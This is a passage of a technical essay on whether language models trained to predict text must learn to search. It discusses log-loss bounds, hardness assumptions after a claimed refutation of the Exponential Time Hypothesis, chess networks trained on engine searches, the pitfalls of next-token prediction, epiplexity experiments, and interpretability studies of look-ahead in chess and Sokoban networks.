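In the hash example, the predictor gives no information about a bit until it gives the bit's exact value. *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (Belova, Dementiev and Sagunov, 2026) studies a predictor that gives a little information about every part of the answer. Each problem is to find a subset of a set of n elements that passes a quick check, such as a small set of points in a network whose removal leaves no closed loops. Exhaustive search goes through all 2^n subsets. The predictor guesses, for each element, whether it belongs to one particular solution, and is right with probability 1/2 + ε.

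The algorithm starts with the set of elements for which the guess was "yes". On average, this set differs from the solution in at most (1/2 − ε)n elements. To allow for guesses that are less accurate than average, the algorithm checks every set that differs from the starting set in at most (1/2 − ε/2)n elements. Although this limit is only slightly below n/2, it excludes nearly all subsets when n is large, because most subsets differ from any given one in very close to half the elements. The running time falls from 2^n to (2 − Ω(ε²))^n, where Ω(ε²) is at least some fixed multiple of ε².

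For 1,000 elements and guesses that are right 60 percent of the time, the number of sets to check falls from 2^1000 to about 2^990. That is over 1,000 times fewer, but still far too many to check. If the errors are fully independent, the algorithm has a less than 1 percent chance of missing the solution. Belova and colleagues require only that the errors be independent in pairs, and under that weaker assumption their upper bound on this chance is 10 percent.

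They also speed up *monotone local search*, which is faster than exhaustive search. It guesses part of the solution, then uses another algorithm to complete it. If completing a solution with k missing elements takes about c^k steps, the whole method takes about (2 − 1/c)^n steps. Choosing more of the guessed part from the "yes" elements lowers the base, again by an amount proportional to ε².

The log loss gives nearly the same estimate. A predictor that is right 60 percent of the time, and assigns 60 percent probability to each of its predictions, has an average log loss of 0.971 bits per element, or 971 bits on a typical solution with 1,000 elements. By the formula above, drawing candidates from it would take about 2^971 attempts. The figure of 2^990 is higher because it includes a margin for bad luck.

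Conversely, if a class of random problems with a single solution really takes 2^(0.99n) steps to solve, a fast predictor must have a loss of nearly 0.99 bits per element, so on average it can't be right about much more than 56 percent of the elements. Belova and colleagues assume that a useful predictor exists and don't train one, so we can't learn from their theorem which problems allow even 56 percent accuracy.

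### What the bound assumes

The bound needs the many problems in a training text to be hard on average, and a long average solving time isn't enough to establish that. Suppose a predictor gives the right answer probability 1 on half of the problems and 2^−40 on the other half. The solver built from it needs about 2^39 attempts on average, almost all of them on the hard half, but the predictor's average loss is only 20 bits.

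Cryptographers usually state hardness in a way that avoids this. They assume that a solver running for time t on a random problem succeeds with probability at most t/S. Drawing one candidate from the predictor takes time T, so the average probability the predictor gives to right answers is at most T/S. The average of log2(1/p) is at least log2(1/p) for the average p, so the average loss is at least log2 S − log2 T. For the hash, where S is 2^40 tests, this gives exactly the 10 bits that the bit-by-bit predictor lost.

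This version doesn't use a checker, because the solver makes only one attempt. Finding answers with the predictor does require a checker, and it has to be available at the time. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. If they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they couldn't tell that it was a good solution without building one. A predictor that gave the sketch a probability of one in a thousand wouldn't help them much.

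Formal proof checkers are about as good as any checker, but they only test whether a proof establishes the statement it is attached to. A person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker running time than in the paper. Most published proofs have no Lean version, and for those V includes weeks of a referee's time.

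When a problem has many valid answers, a good solver is not necessarily a good predictor. Suppose that 2^20 of the 2^40 strings would satisfy the checker and the writer recorded one of them at random. A solver needs about 2^20 tests to find a valid string. A predictor with unlimited computation can find all of them and still lose 20 bits, because it has no information about which one the writer chose. The bound is still true but no longer informative, since with 2^30 tests it gives a minimum below zero.

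When a problem has only one answer, a solver is also a predictor, because it can give its answer probability 1. But a system that could prove any theorem in seconds might still be bad at predicting what journals will publish.

### Which hardness assumptions remain

The bound depends on the value of S, and nobody has proved that S is large for any problem with a quick checker. Until October 2026, many researchers would have taken a value for S from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that log2 S for the hardest 3SAT formulas grows in proportion to n, the number of variables.

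The refutation changes less in practice than it might seem. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, points out that an algorithm from 1985 already took only about 1.618^n steps, compared with 2^n for exhaustive search. For 100 variables this lowers log2 S from 100 to 69. The new exponent is roughly n × log log n / √(log n). Leaving out the constant factor, it is still 97 percent of n for a million variables and half of n for 2^256 variables. The constant makes the exponent larger. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm only does exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), expects no version of it ever to beat the programs that engineers already use for such problems.

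The running time is also far from polynomial. It is 2^o(n), so the exponent grows more slowly than n. With 10,000 variables, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps needs 2^100, while one that takes n³ steps needs about 2^40. A predictor that runs for 2^50 steps would have to lose at least 50 bits in the first case and might lose nothing in the second. As far as anyone knows, 3SAT takes more than polynomial time.

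Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the algorithm gives no faster way to solve some other famous problems, because translating them into 3SAT creates too many variables. For example, finding the shortest tour through n cities still takes about 2^n steps. Speeding up every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly would require solving 3SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The results that researchers had derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but haven't been disproved, and some may be true for other reasons.

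Computer scientists are now choosing weaker assumptions, such as the surviving conjecture that Brunner and colleagues use. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests assuming only that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. Under either assumption, log2 S for the hardest formulas still grows as a power of n.

Gasarch's post also covers two conjectures that failed by smaller margins. The first was that no algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, could improve on n² steps by a fixed power of n. Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that lowers log2 S by 0.016 bits. Anthropic also improved the algorithm for shortest paths in a network from n³ to n^2.9995, which saves even less. Although both conjectures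 are false, a predictor's minimum loss has hardly changed.

P versus NP is still open, but even a proof that they differ would not be enough for the bound, which needs problems that are hard on average. The proof would show only that some formulas are hard, and those might be very unusual. Cryptography also needs average-case hardness because it relies on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, notes that basically no function has been proved to be one-way. We only have candidates, such as multiplying two large primes, that nobody has managed to reverse efficiently.

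The published candidates have held up fairly well so far. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that, according to an expert group, Anthropic's lattice algorithm would need more computation to break the two current lattice-based encryption standards than previously known attacks. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, prompted recent government warnings about encryption. A better attack than the publicly known ones may therefore exist. A secret method a thousand times faster would lower the minimum loss by 10 bits, which is little for a 400-bit factor but a quarter of the total for a 40-bit plaintext.

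For ordinary mathematics, there isn't even a candidate value of S. Fortnow calls a world in which people get most of the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography "Optiland", and he thinks we are heading there. In 2022 he doubted that AI would soon fill in the details of his proofs, but within five years it was finding the proofs itself. He now says that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real problems that would need P = NP. If he is right, the bound will stay strong for keys and hashes, which people designed to be hard, but may require very little loss on a typical new theorem.

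## Ways to predict well without searching

A predictor that doesn't search for a proof's key idea has a higher log loss as a result, but the increase can be tiny compared with the loss on the rest of the text. The predictor may also pick up the idea from earlier lines, or apply a rule learned from the results of other people's searches.

### Accepting the loss

Suppose a proof is 20,000 tokens long and a model's loss on it averages 1 bit per token, for a total of 20,000 bits, of which 30 fall on the sentence that introduces the key idea. The idea then accounts for 0.15 percent of the loss. If the model got 1 percent better at predicting everything else, such as notation, grammar and routine algebra, its loss would fall by about 200 bits, more than six times the reduction from predicting the idea with certainty. Most training text isn't proofs. If proofs made up 1 percent of it and had the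 same loss per token as other text, their key ideas would account for 0.0015 percent of the total loss.

The same 30 bits are a serious obstacle for a solver, who would need about 2^30 attempts, or a billion, to find the idea by sampling candidates from this model. Two models can therefore have almost the same average loss even though one finds the proof at once and the other practically never does.

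A surprising token affects training even less than its loss suggests. Each step raises the model's output score for the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. For a token with a loss of 1 bit, 1 − p is one half. For a single token with all 30 bits of loss, it is almost 1. The second token's loss is 30 times as large, but the increase in its score is only about twice as large.

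A standard language model makes one pass through its network for every token, so it can't use more computation on the key idea of a proof than on a comma. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, at selected points, feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps before it commits to a token. Training compares those steps with the tokens that actually follow. On mazes and Sudoku, this worked substantially better than ordinary training.

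Accepting the loss becomes less attractive as a model improves. If the model reduced its loss on the other tokens to 0.01 bits each, they would total about 200 bits, and the key idea's 30 bits would be 13 percent of the overall loss. Real proofs are unlikely to become that predictable, because the author's choices of notation and phrasing still add bits. But a little searching can help early, as with the hashed 40-bit string, where each doubling of the number of tests saved a whole bit.

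### Hints in the preceding text

A predictor incurs the loss on an idea where the text first reveals it, often long before the proof, so there may be little left to guess by the main argument. The title of *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* reveals Gowers's first hint, which is to look for a counterexample. A paper about points in a plane that defines the degree of a number field on its second page is very likely to use number fields. Lemmas also reveal what the proof will use, because few authors prove a lemma they don't need.

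It also helps to know that a proof exists. Someone working on an open problem doesn't know whether the statement is true, or whether anyone can prove it with current methods. A predictor that reads "Theorem 1" followed by "Proof" in a journal can be nearly certain that both hold. It can also put a rough limit on the proof's length, since journals rarely print proofs of more than a few hundred pages.

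However, the predictor also has to predict the hints, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A section title that reveals a 30-bit idea therefore adds about 30 bits to the predictor's log loss, unless the idea was already revealed earlier in the document or sometimes in another one. For example, a model trained on news reports about a proof may have learned the main idea before it processes any of the paper, in which case it is recalling the result of a search.

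Hints can also be wrong. *CausalNTP* (2026) shows a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, failing at a math problem after someone adds a false hint about the answer. It also fails when the addition is an irrelevant sentence, though neither addition changes the question. The paper traces such failures to next-token training itself. In most text, an answer already stated is probably right, so it makes sense for a predictor to rely on it. But a solver facing an open problem gets no hints from people who know the answer, and relying on hints can then do harm.

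### Learning from searches that others ran

*Amortization* means doing heavy computation during training so that a learned rule that needs much less computation can replace it afterwards. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this can go in chess. They had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish searched through possible continuations for 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

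The team then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the program uses the network to rate each legal move once and picks the highest rated, without examining replies. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

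Stockfish solved 99.8 percent of the puzzles with the same 50 milliseconds per move. In a tournament among programs, it had an Elo rating of 2711, compared with 2299 for the network. With that gap, Stockfish should take about 91 percent of the points. Against people playing fast games on Lichess, the network reached 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings are much higher than official ones and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

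The network was also bad at finishing games it had nearly won. Stockfish's estimates gave every forced win the same value, 100 percent, so they did not favor a checkmate in three moves over one in five, and the network could switch between plans until it no longer had a winning position. As a workaround, when the network rated its top five moves above 99 percent, the team used Stockfish, which does search, to check this and choose among them.

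Later networks play better with much less computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, had played against itself using search. The network is rated 2374 when it runs once per move, compared with 2299 for the earlier network on the same scale, and it uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Its rating rises to 2466 if it evaluates the result of every legal move. Search still makes play much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 when it guided a search of 400 simulated continuations per move.

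The weakness is clearest in positions that require looking far ahead. Miłosz and colleagues tested the new network on positions with a forced checkmate. The last column below assumes 30 legal moves per turn and no clever pruning.

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved | Lines in an exhaustive search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% | 30 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 27,000 |
| 3 | 92.6% | 24 million |
| 4 | 77.2% | 22 billion |
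| 5 | 58.0% | 20 trillion |

Little of the decline comes from longer checkmates needing more correct moves in a row. If the network found every move as reliably as it finds a checkmate in one, it would still solve 99.7 percent of the five-move positions. It does the same amount of computation for each position, however deep the solution, though researchers have found signs that chess networks look ahead to some extent internally. Further training by self-play raised the share of four-move positions solved to about 81 percent but added at most 17 points to the rating. Training on puzzles alone raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 percent but lowered playing strength by about 260 points.

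In all these cases the search was still necessary, but it happened before training, and the network learned to approximate its results. This is consistent with the lower bound on a predictor's loss, which compares the predictor only with solvers that start from the same stored information. If the earlier computation covers every case, no further search is needed. A table that reverses the hash of every 40-bit string would fit in about 5.5 terabytes. A table for 256-bit strings would be too large to build, and a network trained on solved examples could not replace it unless the hash had some regularity to learn.

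### When new cases stop resembling old ones

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move. They excluded from its training data all positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece, such as those with three white queens. In unfamiliar positions, the network's ability to make legal moves held up much better than its ability to choose the best one. It agreed with Stockfish's first choice 56 percent of the time on familiar kinds of positions and about 30 percent of the time on the excluded kinds, where 97 percent of its moves were still legal. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it agreed 2 percent of the time and made legal moves 90 percent of the time.

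The decline was uneven. The network scored 68 percent on puzzles with unusual pieces, where usually only one move is good, compared with 71 percent on ordinary puzzles. Results were mixed in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. In a tournament with five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the network placed third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, but its Lichess ratings for the two games were nearly equal. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that the ratings were close because people also rely on memorized openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

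Proofs resemble one another, and AI systems have already adapted some from earlier papers, although mathematics has no collection of 15 billion theorems labeled with their key ideas. It is hard to tell in advance how much an apparently new idea draws on old ones. The sequence of number fields in the unit distance proof surprised experts in the problem, but other researchers had already used such sequences to build error-correcting codes. A model that had learned the technique from that work would still have needed to connect it with points in a plane.

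### A shortcut that prevents planning

Sometimes a network learns a rule that predicts most of a text perfectly, and so never learns to predict the one part that requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a puzzle that needs almost no search. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central point, and every point has a random number. The network reads a shuffled list of the links between points, then the numbers of the center and of a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them.

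With two short arms, the links might be 15→62, 7→40, 40→3 and 7→15, with center 7 and goal 3. The answer is 7, 40, 3. Working backward is easy because only 40 leads to 3 and only 7 leads to 40. Working forward requires a single decision, whether to go from 7 to 40 or to 15.

In ordinary training, the network predicts each number with the true earlier ones in view. After "7, 40", it can find the link that starts with 40 and copy the number at the other end. This rule predicts every step but the first. With five arms of four points each and 100 possible numbers, blind guessing would give a loss of 26.6 bits per path. Copying reduces this to log2(5), or 2.3 bits, all from the first step.

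The networks never got rid of those last bits. After training on 200,000 examples, they picked the correct arm about one time in five with five arms and one time in two with two. This was true even of GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The researchers call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

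Copying is harmful because the later steps of the path could have taught the network to trace links back from the goal, but once it predicts them by copying, they provide no more training signal. Only the loss on the first step remains, and that falls only when the network gets the whole chain of backward steps right. If the network could use any of 10 operations at each of five steps, it would have to find one combination out of 100,000, with no drop in loss to show that it was close.

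The networks could represent the solution. They learned the task easily when the training data gave the paths in reverse, starting from the goal. Replacing the true earlier steps with dummy tokens also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) includes a version of the puzzle that reveals the first step, so the model only has to follow links.

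Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with novels. A model may learn to use the backstory it has just read to predict how a conflict is resolved, without learning to plan a backstory that sets up the ending. Likewise, when a proof opens with an odd-looking lemma, a model can use the lemma to predict how it will be applied ten pages later, without ever learning how anyone thought of stating it.

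### Training to look further ahead

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several changes to the training that let the same kind of network solve the puzzle in the path experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that language models are unable to plan. He attributes the puzzle's difficulty partly to its simplicity, since a task with a single decision has no easier part to learn first.

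One remedy is *multi-token prediction*, in which the network has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on the puzzle with two arms in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 percent however much data they used. When the network also predicted one additional token, accuracy reached 100 percent with half a million examples. They proved that, in a simplified network, the extra output teaches the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then trace the link back from it.

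Networks trained to predict the next token did begin to learn on tree-shaped graphs, where the path forks at every step and copying doesn't work. Their performance improved with more data and larger networks, although multi-token prediction was still better in most settings. On 3SAT formulas, accuracy rose from 10 percent with next-token training to 87 percent when the network predicted seven tokens at a time. The gain was much smaller in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, where accuracy rose from 60 to 65 percent.

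In other tasks, a network trained to predict the next token can manage without learning to plan, but it needs far more data. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." as an example, because its writer needs the punch line before the question. In the paper's simplified version, a network learns to write two siblings and then their parent. If it chose the parent first, it would only need to learn each parent's children, which is 5,000 facts for 100 parents with 50 children each. But training gives it no incentive to plan, because it can predict the parent from the two siblings it has already written. It then has to learn which children can follow which, and there are about 250,000 such pairs.

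Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Training a 2-billion-parameter model to predict several tokens at once raised this share almost fivefold on the sibling task and a related one. The version trained to predict only the next token mostly failed by repeating its training examples. Smaller transformers gained little or nothing from predicting several tokens at once, and the researchers acknowledge that these tasks involve very modest forms of creativity.

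Ordinary language models have some information about the tokens that come later. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that they have a large amount and uses it to generate several tokens at once. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to read upcoming tokens from a model's internal state while it reasoned. For the next two tokens, the right one was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy declined for tokens further ahead, and longer foresight appeared only in tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern.

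In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained networks to predict their own next internal state along with the next token. The method solved nearly every path puzzle they tried and raised accuracy on their version of Countdown from 33 to 59 percent. They also tested it on taxi routes through Manhattan. A network trained only to predict the next token always gave a legal turn as its top prediction on familiar kinds of routes. But when random detours replaced three quarters of its choices, 15 percent of its routes became invalid, compared with 5 percent for the new method.

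The benefit was much smaller in language models with 1.3 billion parameters. The average score on standard tests rose from 58.8 to 59.2 percent, and log loss on web text got worse by about 0.05 bits per token. Log loss improved by about 0.18 bits on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words that depend on a broad context. Over a 20,000-token proof, an extra 0.05 bits per token would add about 1,000 bits, far more than the 30 that the model could save on the key idea. A developer who looked only at average loss would reject the method. But developers can also choose a training method for the abilities it gives the model. Huang and colleagues note that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 are trained partly with multi-token prediction, which improves results in math and programming.

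## What trained networks learn from data that hard computations produced

Researchers can choose how much computation goes into producing training text by generating it with a known program. They then know the lowest possible loss and how much computation is needed to reach it, so they can measure how close a network comes to that loss.

### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two quantities for this purpose. Suppose you want to send someone a dataset in as few bits as possible, and the receiver's computer can run only for a limited time T. You can send a program that assigns probabilities to the data, followed by the bits that correct its predictions. A longer program may predict better and leave less to correct. Some program P makes the expected total as small as possible:

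length of P + log2(1/P(data)).

*Epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, is the length of that program. It measures how much structure a predictor with this much time can find in the data. The other term, *time-bounded entropy*, is the log loss that remains.

Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity both depend on the time limit T. Suppose a good pseudorandom generator stretches a secret 128-bit key into a million bits. With unlimited time, a predictor could test every key against the first few hundred bits and then predict the rest, so its total loss would be about 128 bits. With a realistic time limit, it can't do noticeably better than a coin toss, so the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. The epiplexity is tiny, because a program that gives every bit a probability of 1/2 is very short.

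Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of many sizes and estimate how much each one has learned. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per token to 0.5 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is 250,000 bits. The area is zero if the loss never falls and very small if it drops at once. A stricter method usually gives figures several times smaller but ranks datasets in much the same way.

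### Three rules, 48 steps

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on three elementary cellular automata. Each example paired a row of 64 cells with the row that the rule produces 48 steps later, without the rows in between.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Falls to the minimum almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Highest | Almost none |
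| 54 | Keeps falling slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each new cell is the opposite of the cell to its upper left. Over 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and each cell ends up with the value that started 48 places to its left, wrapping around the ends of the row, so the network only has to learn where to copy from. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a network that recognizes more of these patterns predicts a little better.

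The networks were left with the full loss on rule 30, even though it takes little arithmetic to compute. Running it for 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 lookups in a table of eight entries, and a few lines of ordinary code would bring the loss to zero. But the deepest networks had only nine layers and nowhere to write down the intermediate rows. Training also works by small improvements, and apparently none were available for rule 30 over 48 steps.

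Networks learned to run eight steps of rule 30 forward with the lowest possible loss. When the text gave the later row first and the starting row second, their loss stayed above the minimum. Finzi and colleagues also prove a general version for functions that rearrange the set of n-bit strings and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For these functions, any fast predictor has a higher total loss when the result comes before the input than when it comes after, and the difference grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n. As in the argument about hashes, the proof draws a single guess from the predictor and uses it to reverse the function.

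### Hiding part of the input

Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, on predicting the culprit's name in a murder mystery. Such a story, like the list of products and their prime factors, can be easier to write than to predict, because the writer can choose the murderer first.

A small version of this used rule 30, run for four steps on 32 cells. The network received the starting row with its first h cells removed, for h from 0 to 5, and had to predict the final row one cell at a time. With five hidden cells there are 32 possible starting rows, and each leads to a different final row. As the network receives more of the final row, it could in principle rule out the starting rows that don't fit. An ideal predictor has a total loss of exactly 5 bits, because it ends up identifying one starting row out of 32.

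The networks reached this ideal, with their loss settling at h bits for every h, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues note that a predictor would behave this way if it ran all 2^h candidates through the rule and eliminated those that conflicted with the cells it had seen.

This is the closest the experiments come to showing that prediction training produces a search, but the match is only in behavior. The researchers didn't look for the candidates inside the network. All the networks in this test had three layers of the same width, so the computation per prediction stayed about the same as h increased, while the amount of training grew exponentially. That growth could mean that the network had to fit more candidates into the same space, or just that the right method was harder to find.

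Rule 30 also allows a partial shortcut. Each new cell equals the cell to its upper left, flipped if either of the other two cells above it is 1, so anyone who knows the new cell and those other two can work out the upper-left cell directly. A network could use this to recover hidden cells once it has seen enough of the final row, although predicting the earliest cells well still requires weighing several possibilities.

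In another test, the hidden information was easy to infer. A program generated sequences of eight symbols in which the probability of the next symbol depended only on the current one. The network was given the table of these probabilities, with the entries for some symbols missing. It first learned to use the entries it had, then learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, and its final loss matched the theoretical minimum for doing both. The program never estimated anything, so training for prediction produced a computation that the program had not performed, and this did not require a computationally intensive search.

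### When step-by-step simulation becomes affordable

Finzi and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting the row that rule 54 produces after 64 steps. One group of networks predicted that row directly. A second group, which they call *looped*, wrote out every fourth row leading up to it.

Direct prediction was better with little computation, and its epiplexity rose as the networks presumably learned more kinds of moving pattern and more about how they collide. Above a certain budget, the looped networks suddenly became better. The estimated program length dropped sharply at the same point, probably because these networks had learned to apply the rule itself, which takes very few bits to describe.

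The best choice moved from one kind of network to the other, but no individual network switched methods. Looped networks had also trained on intermediate rows that direct networks never saw, and those that wrote out only every eighth row or fewer had no advantage over direct prediction. The researchers consider the situation unusual. With natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, because the simple underlying program, if there is one, would take far too much computation to run.

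### Chess games in reverse

The order of a text can affect how much a network learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models of up to 160 million parameters on chess games from Lichess. In one version of the data, each game's moves came before its final position, so the model could compute the position by following the moves. In the other, the final position came first, and the model had to predict moves that would lead to it.

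The reversed games were harder to predict, and with enough computation they also had higher epiplexity. At small compute budgets the difference in epiplexity disappeared, probably because the models had only learned surface statistics that both versions share.

The researchers then gave models of both kinds 50,000 further examples of two new tasks. Both kinds did equally well on chess puzzles, but the models trained on reversed games were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much, even though their training text had produced the worse loss. Finzi and colleagues think that inferring the moves forced the model to represent the board in more detail, but they tested this only through the model's performance. Inferring the moves of an amateur game also doesn't require finding good moves.

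### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have to examine a network's internal computation to tell whether it searches. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied Leela Chess Zero's network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without the search program it normally runs with.

Leela's developers trained this version to predict the results of searches that an earlier version had guided. For each position, the target is the share of the search's visits that went to each legal move (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The network therefore learned from something close to an outcome-only record, which included how strongly the search had favored each first move but not the continuations that led to that preference.

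Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it and a rook gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook move (the third move, counting both sides) while it is still choosing the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to the position that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both positions, copied its internal values for one square at one layer from the changed run into the original run, and let the original run finish. Copying the values for the square where the third move lands, after layer 10, lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the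 most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 percent.

They also traced how the information travels. An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that carries information between positions, here the squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, and setting just this one to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting all of the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had much less effect.

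Dozens of other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The researchers blocked the ones that matched the piece making the third move, so the network couldn't use them to process what that piece would do from its new square. In puzzles with longer solutions, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent with an untrained copy of the network.

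Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which Leela had no clear preference between two good first moves. Disrupting the square where one option's third move would land often made the network more likely to choose the other option, as we would expect if it compares where they lead. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh. The layer 12 head responded to how the moves' squares relate to one another, regardless of where the moves came in the sequence. Cruz says the results can't settle whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

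A newer Leela network appears to process its candidate moves largely in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's components with more interpretable approximations and traced which of these contributed to each move. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8 percent and a worse move 35.8 percent. They found that it had given too much weight to what one pawn was defending.

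### Solutions that later layers override

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network often works out a solution and then doesn't play it. After each layer, they read off the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not.

The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. The same interventions had similar effects, and a classifier could still read the third move up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that the network solved. A separate output that estimates the chance of winning gave the higher estimate to the position after the correct move in 97 percent of cases. But the correct moves were mostly sacrifices and checks, and the last layers favored quieter moves that kept the king safe. When the researchers shifted the network's internal values to give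 less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

The training targets did not cause this. Sandmann and colleagues took the search that produces those targets and ran it on these puzzles, and on average it gave 93 percent of its visits to the correct move. Favoring safe moves probably works well in the positions the network trained on, and that preference carried over to positions where it is wrong. A predictor can therefore contain something like a search and still base its final probabilities on a rule of thumb.

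Leela is good evidence that a network can acquire at least part of a search from the results of other searches, but weaker evidence about networks trained on text. The searches it learned to predict were nearly always for the best move, so predicting them is almost the same task as playing well. Jenner and colleagues point out that chess may favor look-ahead more than most tasks do, and that their findings don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

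### Plans in Sokoban networks

The most detailed account of planning inside a network describes one that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban through reward, with no records to predict. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network is *recurrent*, which means it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps an internal state between moves.

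*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such a network forms plans internally, and that altering a plan changes what the network does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network builds these plans. Parts of its internal state act as maps of the board, with one or more for each direction. A high value on a square means that a box there will later move in that direction.

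At each step, the network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. This closely fits the definition of search, since the network builds candidate plans and rules some of them out. Erasing the stored values in the 59 maps that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the 37 other maps.

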